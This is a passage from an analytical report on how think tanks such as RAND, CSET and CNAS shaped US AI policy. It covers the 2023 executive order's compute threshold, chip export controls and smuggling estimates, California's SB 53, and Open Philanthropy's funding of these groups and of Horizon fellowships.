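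The mistake doesn't help RAND much, because Matheny was a trustee both when Alstott testified and when Biden signed the order. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested, so Matheny was not supposed to profit from the company's success. Even so, RAND should have expected questions, because he had a part in governing a company that the reporting rules could cover while his staff were helping to write those rules.

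The letter's other claims vary in accuracy:

- Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, as Cruz writes. She was still on it when Biden signed the order, and also on November 17, when the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That makes her an odd example of someone protecting the company's commercial interests.
- Cruz calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, since its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It did have close personal ties to both companies. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
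- Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks and received Open Philanthropy money. Cruz cites the institute's own website for this.

None of these ties shows that the order favored the companies. The 10²⁶ threshold required reports from the largest developers but not their smaller rivals, which is the opposite of what an established company would normally want. Cruz could reply that a rich company can afford reporting more easily than a challenger about to cross the threshold, or that the companies hoped for stricter rules later. Those suspicions are reasonable, but he would need evidence about how the order was drafted to support them.

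### Influence or a shared origin

The order could resemble the testimony even if RAND changed nothing in it. The people involved had similar careers and had probably discussed these ideas for years. Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and both Alstott and Murdick had worked there. Matheny was also CSET's founding director, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had come from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that both men had ties to CSET while in government, but cautions that this doesn't mean the center or its donors dictated their opinions.

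Some of the measures are also older than RAND's involvement. The order's rules on cloud customers build on an order President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, which aimed to make American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. Nevo pointed out that AI companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House on protecting model weights. Before any witness spoke at the September hearing, Romney mentioned that some people had suggested controlling AI through its chips.

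Even the shared figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2023, 10²⁶ was the obvious choice for an official who wanted a round number somewhat above the largest existing model. The 50 base pairs or the 10,000 chips would have been stronger evidence, because two drafters working separately would be less likely to choose them, but neither is in the order. We also can't assume that the White House took the number from the testimony. If Alstott was already working on the draft in September, he might have been telling the Senate about a figure that officials had chosen.

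Dated drafts would settle much of the question of RAND's influence on the order. For example, if the White House's August version had no compute threshold, RAND sent a paragraph containing 10²⁶ in September, and the October version included that paragraph with few changes, that would show that RAND influenced the text. If the August version already had the threshold and RAND only tidied the definitions, its influence was much smaller. It would also help to see any RAND proposals that officials rejected, particularly if the drafts included the independent assessments that Alstott wanted and the order lacks. Cruz was right to ask RAND to explain its role in detail, though he combined the request with accusations about censorship.

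Even with drafts, we couldn't tell what would have happened without RAND. We would also want to know whether other advisers were offering similar text and whether officials had planned a threshold before they asked for help. On the present evidence, RAND probably shaped the wording and details of section 4, and may have supplied the threshold. The evidence that it gave the White House the basic idea of overseeing AI through computing power is much weaker.

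### After the revocation

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. A think tank can influence policy quickly by helping to write an executive order, but the order may last only as long as the administration.

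Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, selects models for examination by their cyber abilities instead of by compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies would use classified tests of those abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model," a term the order gave them until August 1 to define. Companies can then volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Testing abilities directly avoids the weakness of using compute as a proxy for danger, but a developer can't apply a classified test to a model it is still planning.

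Parts of the 2026 policy are closer to Alstott's recommendations than Biden's order was. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities, similar to the information sharing Alstott wanted, and the 30-day review is a voluntary version of outside assessment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order contained no such power. The Trump administration had revoked the order RAND helped write and had little reason to follow RAND, so this is some evidence that governments can arrive at these measures independently once they take the risks seriously. By 2026, though, the ideas had been discussed publicly for three years, and RAND had helped spread them.

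Compute thresholds remain in legislation. The EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁵. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶. In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the two states' thresholds will stand unless a court, Congress or their own legislatures remove them.

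## Two further cases: AI chip controls and California's frontier AI law

Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government on AI models and computing clusters that exceeded set thresholds of computing power. His administration had already regulated computing power much more forcefully in October 2022, when it began requiring a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and refusing nearly all applications. CSET had published much of the public research on the subject, and several of its former staff were in the White House by then. California's process was more open. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, the governor asked a group of academics for advice, and the bill's author then rewrote his next bill to draw on their report.

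### CSET's research on chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the enormous number of simple multiplications and additions that AI models need. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (April 2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET explained to nontechnical readers that training a leading model on ordinary processors or much older AI chips would take so much more time and electricity that the cost would be far too high.

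In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (January 2021), Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson estimated that the United States contributed 39% of the value of the world's chip supply chain, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe together contributed 53%, and China contributed 6%. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States made the most advanced chipmaking machines, which every leading factory needed to operate.

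Khan had already turned this into a policy option with another CSET colleague, Carrick Flynn, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, an April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. They argued that if the three countries withheld the machines, China would find it nearly impossible to build advanced chip factories and would have to keep buying chips from abroad. The countries that sold those chips would then keep some control over who got them.

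### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Khan went to the National Security Council, where Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, ran the technology directorate. Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner.

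Buchanan came on a secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or certain nonprofits, normally for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency and the employer agree on who pays. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024), all of Stanford Law School, call this "governing by assignment" and describe it as a response to a serious shortage of experts in government, particularly in science and technology. They say legal scholars have overlooked it.

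The Washington Examiner obtained Buchanan's paperwork through a freedom of information request and published its account in April 2026. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore covered his pay, whereas some fellows who work in government are paid by a philanthropy.

The Washington Examiner reports that some people see the arrangement as a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy and, through it, of CSET, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House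 staff." He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

The dates don't fit the most suspicious version of this story. CSET was publishing on chips by 2019, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the October 2022 rule. But Buchanan's reply doesn't rule out CSET's influence through him, because he could have brought the views he developed there into government without anyone instructing him. *The AI Triad*, which he wrote for CSET in August 2020, described computing power as one of the three ingredients of modern AI and discussed export controls as a way to limit it.

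### The rule of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the rule on October 7, 2022. Its main test for chips had two parts. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

score = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

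Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on H800s, a newer chip that also complied with the earlier rules. They estimate that the chips DeepSeek bought before the change performed only 10 to 30 percent worse than the versions sold elsewhere.

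The rule followed CSET's advice by restricting the sale of chipmaking machines to China. However, Khan and Flynn had wanted the United States to act with Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed to join only in 2023. Their plan also assumed that China would keep buying foreign chips. The US government withheld the best chips as well as the machines, which reduced China's dependence on foreign chips and gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own.

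A later CSET paper, *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), may help explain the change. It found that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies were getting American chips despite rules against selling to them. If officials couldn't keep chips from particular buyers, restricting sales to the whole country was an obvious next step.

Officials also had other sources for these ideas. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and it cut off the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC from much American technology in 2020. A national commission on AI recommended tighter controls on the machines in March 2021, though Matheny was one of its members, so its advice wasn't independent of CSET. Since the government was already moving in this direction, CSET probably affected how far and how precisely it moved, and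 more through the people it sent than through its reports.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Once the rule existed, think tanks turned to enforcement. In CNAS (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. They also gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle in more than 12,500 in 2024. In June 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

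Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each unknown quantity a range, had a computer draw values from the ranges many times, and looked at how the totals were distributed. They modeled two ways of smuggling:

- *Small resellers.* Between 38 and 150 vendors each sell between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, which shell companies buy in other countries.
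- *False cloud companies.* Between one and ten companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them to China.

They gave a 75 percent chance that only the resellers mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole approach was wrong.

The resellers account for most of the result. The middle of each range, on a scale suited to ranges this wide, is about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month:

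75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

The number of vendors varies by a factor of four, but monthly sales per vendor vary by a factor of nearly 60, so the estimate depends mainly on how much each vendor sells. Grunewald and Fist write that the news reports they collected imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month. They used this average as the bottom of their range. If they had used it as the middle, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips.

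They chose a higher estimate because reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and the largest smugglers may avoid reporters altogether. That choice is defensible, but it is a judgment, and it accounts for most of the difference between 15,000 and 140,000. They also acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

Grunewald and Fist also found 132 online listings in China for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 chips, which is consistent with the model. This is limited support, because some of the listings were probably fake and they had used searches of the same websites to help set the model's number of vendors.

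The paper describes its result with varying confidence. At one point the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips were smuggled" in 2024. Elsewhere a figure above 100,000 is only more likely than not. A congressional aide who copied the first version into a memo would turn a number near the middle of the distribution into a minimum. (The general warning was sound, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, judges that later reporting bore out CNAS's 2023 expectation of larger-scale smuggling.)

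Grunewald worked at IAPS, and Fist was an adjunct at CNAS, which published the paper with money from Open Philanthropy. An official who heard the estimate from both organizations would still have only one independent source for it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

One of the six recommendations in the 2025 paper was for chips that can prove roughly where they are. The chip answers a signal from a trusted server at a known location, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

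maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers, too close to be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than a signal can travel through the cable. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection could also cause the delay, so the method works only if owners have to pass the check regularly.

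In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate. It would require this kind of location check on restricted chips within six months, and exporters would have to tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming that it was outside prohibited countries.

CNAS's estimate of 140,000 came out the following month, so it can't have prompted the bills, which Grunewald and Fist cite. CNAS's earlier work is a more plausible influence. The think tank warned about smuggling in 2023, and in January 2024 it published *Secure, Governable Chips*, on building controls into the hardware. The June estimate could still have helped the bills' supporters by giving them a large number to quote.

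The controls have outlasted Biden's presidency in a looser form. The Washington Examiner writes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. Grunewald and Fist describe the ban on sales to China as still in force in June 2025, so the newspaper was probably referring to a January 2025 rule that limited exports to most of the world, which the Commerce Department dropped that May.

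The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it allowed sales again that summer. Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the department began considering those applications case by case. It continued to restrict Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. CSET and CNAS had treated the controls as a matter of national security, and the government now also uses them in trade negotiations.

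### California's expert group

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the California legislature in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, Newsom accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology.

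The same month, Newsom asked three people to help California find an effective approach, including "suitable guardrails to minimize material risks." They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. All three took part as individuals. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, so Newsom had some idea of her views on a strict law.

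The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, after a first round of review by outside experts. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risk; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist skeptical of many such warnings; Markus Anderljung of GovAI; and Helen Toner of CSET. Anyone could then comment through an online form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and nonprofits.

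Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June, with a summary of the comments and their changes. They strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on training compute, added new evidence of risk, and clarified that their proposed legal protection was for outside researchers, not AI companies. Some commenters objected to comparisons with the tobacco and oil industries, arguing that AI companies publish more about the dangers of their products. The final version kept the comparisons, with a note that they weren't meant to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

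In their report, Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill. Their main idea is "trust but verify", meaning developers should disclose how they handle risk and outsiders should be able to check. They also argue that policymakers needn't wait for harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. Because the evidence on catastrophic AI risk is incomplete, they favor rules that produce more, such as required disclosures and incident reports.

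Some of the report's evidence came from its authors' earlier work. Its claim that companies disclose little relies on a 2024 transparency index, in which developers scored an average of 31 percent on how they reduce risks. Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, had also led the index. The report also builds on an earlier federal recommendation on incident reporting that some of its authors had helped write, which it discloses in a footnote. Such overlaps are common when a government asks leading researchers for advice, but they mean that the group was partly assessing its own work.

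### From the report to SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates Wiener's new bill to January 7, 2025, before the group had published a draft. The state senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener added the transparency rules in July, a month after the final report. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

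The three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 told the legislature that the California report was the bill's foundation. The table compares this claim with the final law.

| Recommendation in the California report | What SB 53 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and must follow it | Strong |
| Disclose tests carried out before release | Developers publish a report with each new frontier model; large ones include their assessments of catastrophic risk | Strong |
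| Encourage independent evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Large developers state how far they used outside evaluators. No duty to use any, and no new protection for researchers | Weak |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors and reports of conduct that breaks no law | Protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the act | Partial |
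| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger. The public can report too | Strong |
| Don't rely on compute alone, and make thresholds easy to change | Covers models above 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A state agency recommends updates each year | Partial |
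| Disclose where training data came from and how people use the models | Nothing new on either (an earlier California law covers some information on data) | None |

The sponsors were right about the main provisions, but they also wrote that the state attorney general could change the definition of a large developer, a power in line with the report's advice on thresholds. An earlier draft included that power, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

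The revenue test in SB 53 also departs from the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who warned against judging AI developers by ordinary measures of company size. They gave the example of DeepSeek, a fairly small company with very influential models. Under SB 53, a company like that could avoid the heavier duties however capable its models were. But they also wrote that exempting small businesses makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, and the legislature apparently cared more about that aim.

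The match is weaker evidence of the group's influence than it appears. Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had already included safety plans, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, so he could have kept these provisions without reading the report. The public reporting channel is better evidence, since SB 1047 had nothing equivalent. The group's main effect was probably political. Newsom had chosen its leaders, so vetoing a bill that followed their advice would have been awkward for him, and Wiener had good reason to present his bill as following it.

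### Who asked for the advice, and what it did to the options

Newsom asked for the California report. CSET chose to study chips, with foundation money, before the administration that used its research took office. An official who commissions advice is more likely to read it, but can also choose advisers who will say what she wants to hear. A think tank that picks its own subject can raise a problem that no official has noticed, but its funder then has more influence over which problems it raises.

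CSET's early papers gave policymakers more options. Those who worried about Chinese technology had mostly been discussing penalties for particular companies, and Khan and his coauthors showed them where a few countries controlled the whole industry. CNAS's 2025 paper offered a narrower range. Its six recommendations were all ways to enforce the controls better, and it didn't compare them with relaxing or ending the controls. In Pielke's terms, this was fairly open issue advocacy. Other think tanks proposed some of the enforcement options it left out. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggested certified distributors and approved shipping companies instead of checks on the chip itself.

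The California group came closer to Pielke's honest broker. It compared four kinds of threshold, based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's test results and the model's effect on the public, and explained the drawbacks of each. After a year of argument over whether to pass SB 1047 or nothing, the group made a law based on transparency look like a serious alternative. But its report gives little attention to legal liability or to stopping the release of a dangerous model, so it would have been little help to a legislator who still wanted those parts of SB 1047.

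### What the public could see

Anyone tracing the origins of SB 53 can read the draft report, the summary of comments, the final version and an official analysis that lists the bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents. But the group summarized the comments without naming who sent them, so readers can't tell whether a company or a university persuaded it to change a passage. There is also no public record of what companies told the governor's office before he signed the bill.

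The chip rule's origins were much harder to follow. CSET's papers were public, but the discussions in which officials turned ideas into a rule were not, and the documents on Buchanan's secondment came out three and a half years after the rule did. CNAS used more visible methods, sending BIS a formal comment on the October 2023 version of the rule (CNAS 2024) and proposing wording for a new regulation in the 2025 paper. If BIS adopts that wording, anyone will be able to compare the proposal with the regulation, which nobody outside the process can do with the drafts that RAND gave the White House.

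A government could make secondments less obscure by publishing each secondee's name, employer, pay arrangement and duties when the assignment begins. That wouldn't reveal who suggested what in a meeting, but people could ask about conflicts of interest while the policy could still change.

### What a case history can prove

How much a piece of evidence tells us about influence depends on how likely we would be to see it if the broker had made no difference. In the language of probability:

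new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the advice mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Wiener would add transparency rules in his July 2025 amendments if the report had influenced him, and a 60 percent chance that he would add them anyway, since he had tried something similar in 2024. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began at even odds that the report mattered should move only to 60 percent. For the public reporting channel, the chances might be 50 percent and 10 percent. That ratio is 5, which would move the same person to about 83 percent. A match is stronger evidence of influence when it would have been unlikely otherwise, which is why the missing 50 base pairs mattered in RAND's case.

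Case histories are better at ruling claims out than at proving them. Dates alone show that CNAS's June 2025 estimate didn't cause the May bills and that CSET didn't begin its chip research to benefit Anthropic. A case history can also establish that a route existed, as Buchanan's documents do for CSET and the White House. But as with RAND and the executive order, it can't show what officials would have done without the broker. It also can't show that the advice was good, since the chip controls could have been a mistake even if CSET brought them about.

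These cases are also a biased sample. The executive order, the chip rule and SB 53 are well known because governments acted, so people looked for the advisers behind them. For every paper like Khan's there may be dozens that no official opened, and those leave almost nothing to trace. Even if brokers clearly mattered in all three cases, we would not know how often a think tank's report changes policy.

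## Who pays the brokers: evidence from grant and funding records

RAND, CSET and CNAS had all received money from Open Philanthropy by the time they advised on the executive order or the chip controls. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, so outsiders can check much of this funding. But reporters and critics have added up the grants in different ways, and the largest totals include money not yet given.

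### What the funder hoped to achieve

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* begins with a precedent from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his coauthors to present their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and the program it created helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

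RAND's work on the 2023 executive order followed much the same course. A foundation paid experts who briefed officials and then helped with the text. Open Philanthropy had described this approach as a model well before anyone reported on RAND's drafting. It presumably had no objection in principle to the drafting, but that doesn't mean it asked for it or knew about it.

The funder was much less sure which laws it wanted. It couldn't tell whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favoring development in countries with lower safety standards. It gives an example of what this kind of doubt does to the value of a grant. Suppose $1 million has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance that the grant does equal harm, the expected benefit falls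 by half:

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20

A funder that reasons this way will hesitate to back a particular rule and find it safer to pay for research, training and advisers who can work out later what to recommend. Up to 2020, Open Philanthropy mostly made grants of this kind, though it also funded advocacy for a few goals it had become confident about.

### The gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, spend nearly all of its AI money for RAND at his discretion, a term described in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The table adds three other records: Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*; Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the funder's database; and Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023).

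| Date | Sum | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Politico |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a center for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Open Philanthropy |
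| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total $42 million, or $52 million with the biosecurity grant. Some of the $42 million paid for work only loosely related to AI, such as the China center.

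Quoted totals for 2023 differ because they include different gifts. Politico's "more than $15 million" is the April gift plus the biosecurity grant, or $15.5 million. The April and October gifts, which the funder classed as AI work, total $16 million. All three total $26 million, which is the most likely source of the $25 million figure. None of these totals is wrong, but adding any two together counts the April gift twice.

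The gifts gave Open Philanthropy little control over any particular report. By its own account, it had already made its main choice when it picked Matheny to spend the money, because his past work on technology and security had impressed it. A funder can have a lot of influence by choosing the right person at that stage, and it can later decline to renew its funding.

### The gifts to CSET, CNAS, GovAI and IAPS

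CSET received much larger grants. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years to launch the center, and Open Philanthropy's record of the same title dates the launch to January 2019. The funder added $42 million in 2021, bringing the total to the $97 million that critics usually cite.

CSET reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. The extra few million may have come from the Hewlett Foundation and other supporters, which CSET credited in the same announcement. But a second account on its site describes the $42 million as CSET's third round of funding, so another grant may have come in between.

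Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said the funding arrangement let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. This is an advantage over contract research, where the sponsor usually specifies the question. But the arrangement also made CSET dependent on one donor's continued approval, with no smaller contracts to fall back on.

CNAS received smaller sums for narrower purposes. Open Philanthropy's list of grants up to 2020 has four to CNAS, two for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and two for Paul Scharre, who studies military AI. In September 2021 CNAS received an 18-month grant of $101,187 for a working group on the dangers of military uses of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2025 paper on chip smuggling.

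The same list includes grants to GovAI through Oxford in 2018 and 2020, and an earlier grant to Yale for Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. The list doesn't show what share of GovAI's funding these grants made up, but GovAI has said that Open Philanthropy supplied the majority of its funding. IAPS's funding is harder to trace because a grant for its work would normally go to its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which also does research on other causes.

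### Small shares and large ones

At CSET, the funder's share was close to the whole budget. CSET reports $5 million over five years from Hewlett. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page adds $275,000 in 2024, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $750,000 in two grants. Set against $97 million, these leave Open Philanthropy with about 94% of the money:

97 ÷ (97 + 5 + 0.275 + 0.75) ≈ 0.94

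The true share is a little lower, since CSET also has corporate donors and support from Georgetown. The calculation stops at 2025, when the $42 million was due to run out. After that, Open Philanthropy was still the only donor in CSET's top funding band, but the band doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy paid for half the budget or nearly all of it.

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. In January 2025, the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, published a database of funding for the largest American think tanks. It lists about $1.4 billion from the US government to RAND since 2019, or roughly $280 million a year. Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND averaged $14 million a year from 2023 to 2025, which is less than 5% of the two sources combined and an even smaller share of RAND's total income.

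Open Philanthropy has been paying RAND about $14 million a year for AI and related work. That is about as much as it paid to run nearly all of CSET, which received $97 million over seven years. The similarity is easy to miss because RAND is so large. To use invented figures, Open Philanthropy's gifts could cover 70% of RAND's AI policy research if that research cost $20 million a year, and 28% if it cost $50 million. RAND lists everyone who paid $100,000 or more but doesn't give amounts, so a reader can't tell which share is closer to the truth.

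The Technology and Security Policy Center received $6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and had at least one other philanthropic donor. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records about $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is, like Open Philanthropy, one of the main donors on catastrophic AI risk. A second donor with the same concerns helps protect a center against losing its funding, but does less to protect it against blind spots the donors share.

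An official reading a RAND report on AI can't judge how much the research depended on a funder from that funder's share of RAND's total income. If one foundation funds an AI researcher's project, the Army's payments to RAND for logistics research don't make the researcher less dependent on that foundation. But with this other income, RAND as a whole could survive losing the foundation, so its managers may find it easier to defend an unwelcome finding.

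### Paying for people

Grants also pay for staff inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of the people it places in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported on October 13, 2023, that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington this way.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI companies, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, in two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

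Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where it came from.

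Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursues no particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon's founders began the fellowship as its consultants and later ran it through their own organization. He said Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while the founders were its consultants. Both men pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

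Politico found an August 2022 document that complicates the denial. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. An applicant could reasonably conclude that an interest in catastrophic risk would help, which would affect who applied even if nobody screened for it afterward.

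The offices mostly played down the fellows' importance. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's said the fellow in his office had limited involvement in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow permanently, but said the fellow had worked largely on the law that subsidizes American chip factories. The report gives much stronger evidence of where the fellows worked than of what they changed.

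Other journalists soon repeated the story in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune four days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." "Covertly" is hard to justify, because Horizon had published many of the placements on its own website, where Politico found them. Still, few people who met a fellow would have known who had paid for the job.

People on both sides agree that the fellowships were possible because Congress and the agencies had too few staff who understood AI. Zwetsloot said he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. An office that turns down a free fellow may rely on company lobbyists instead.

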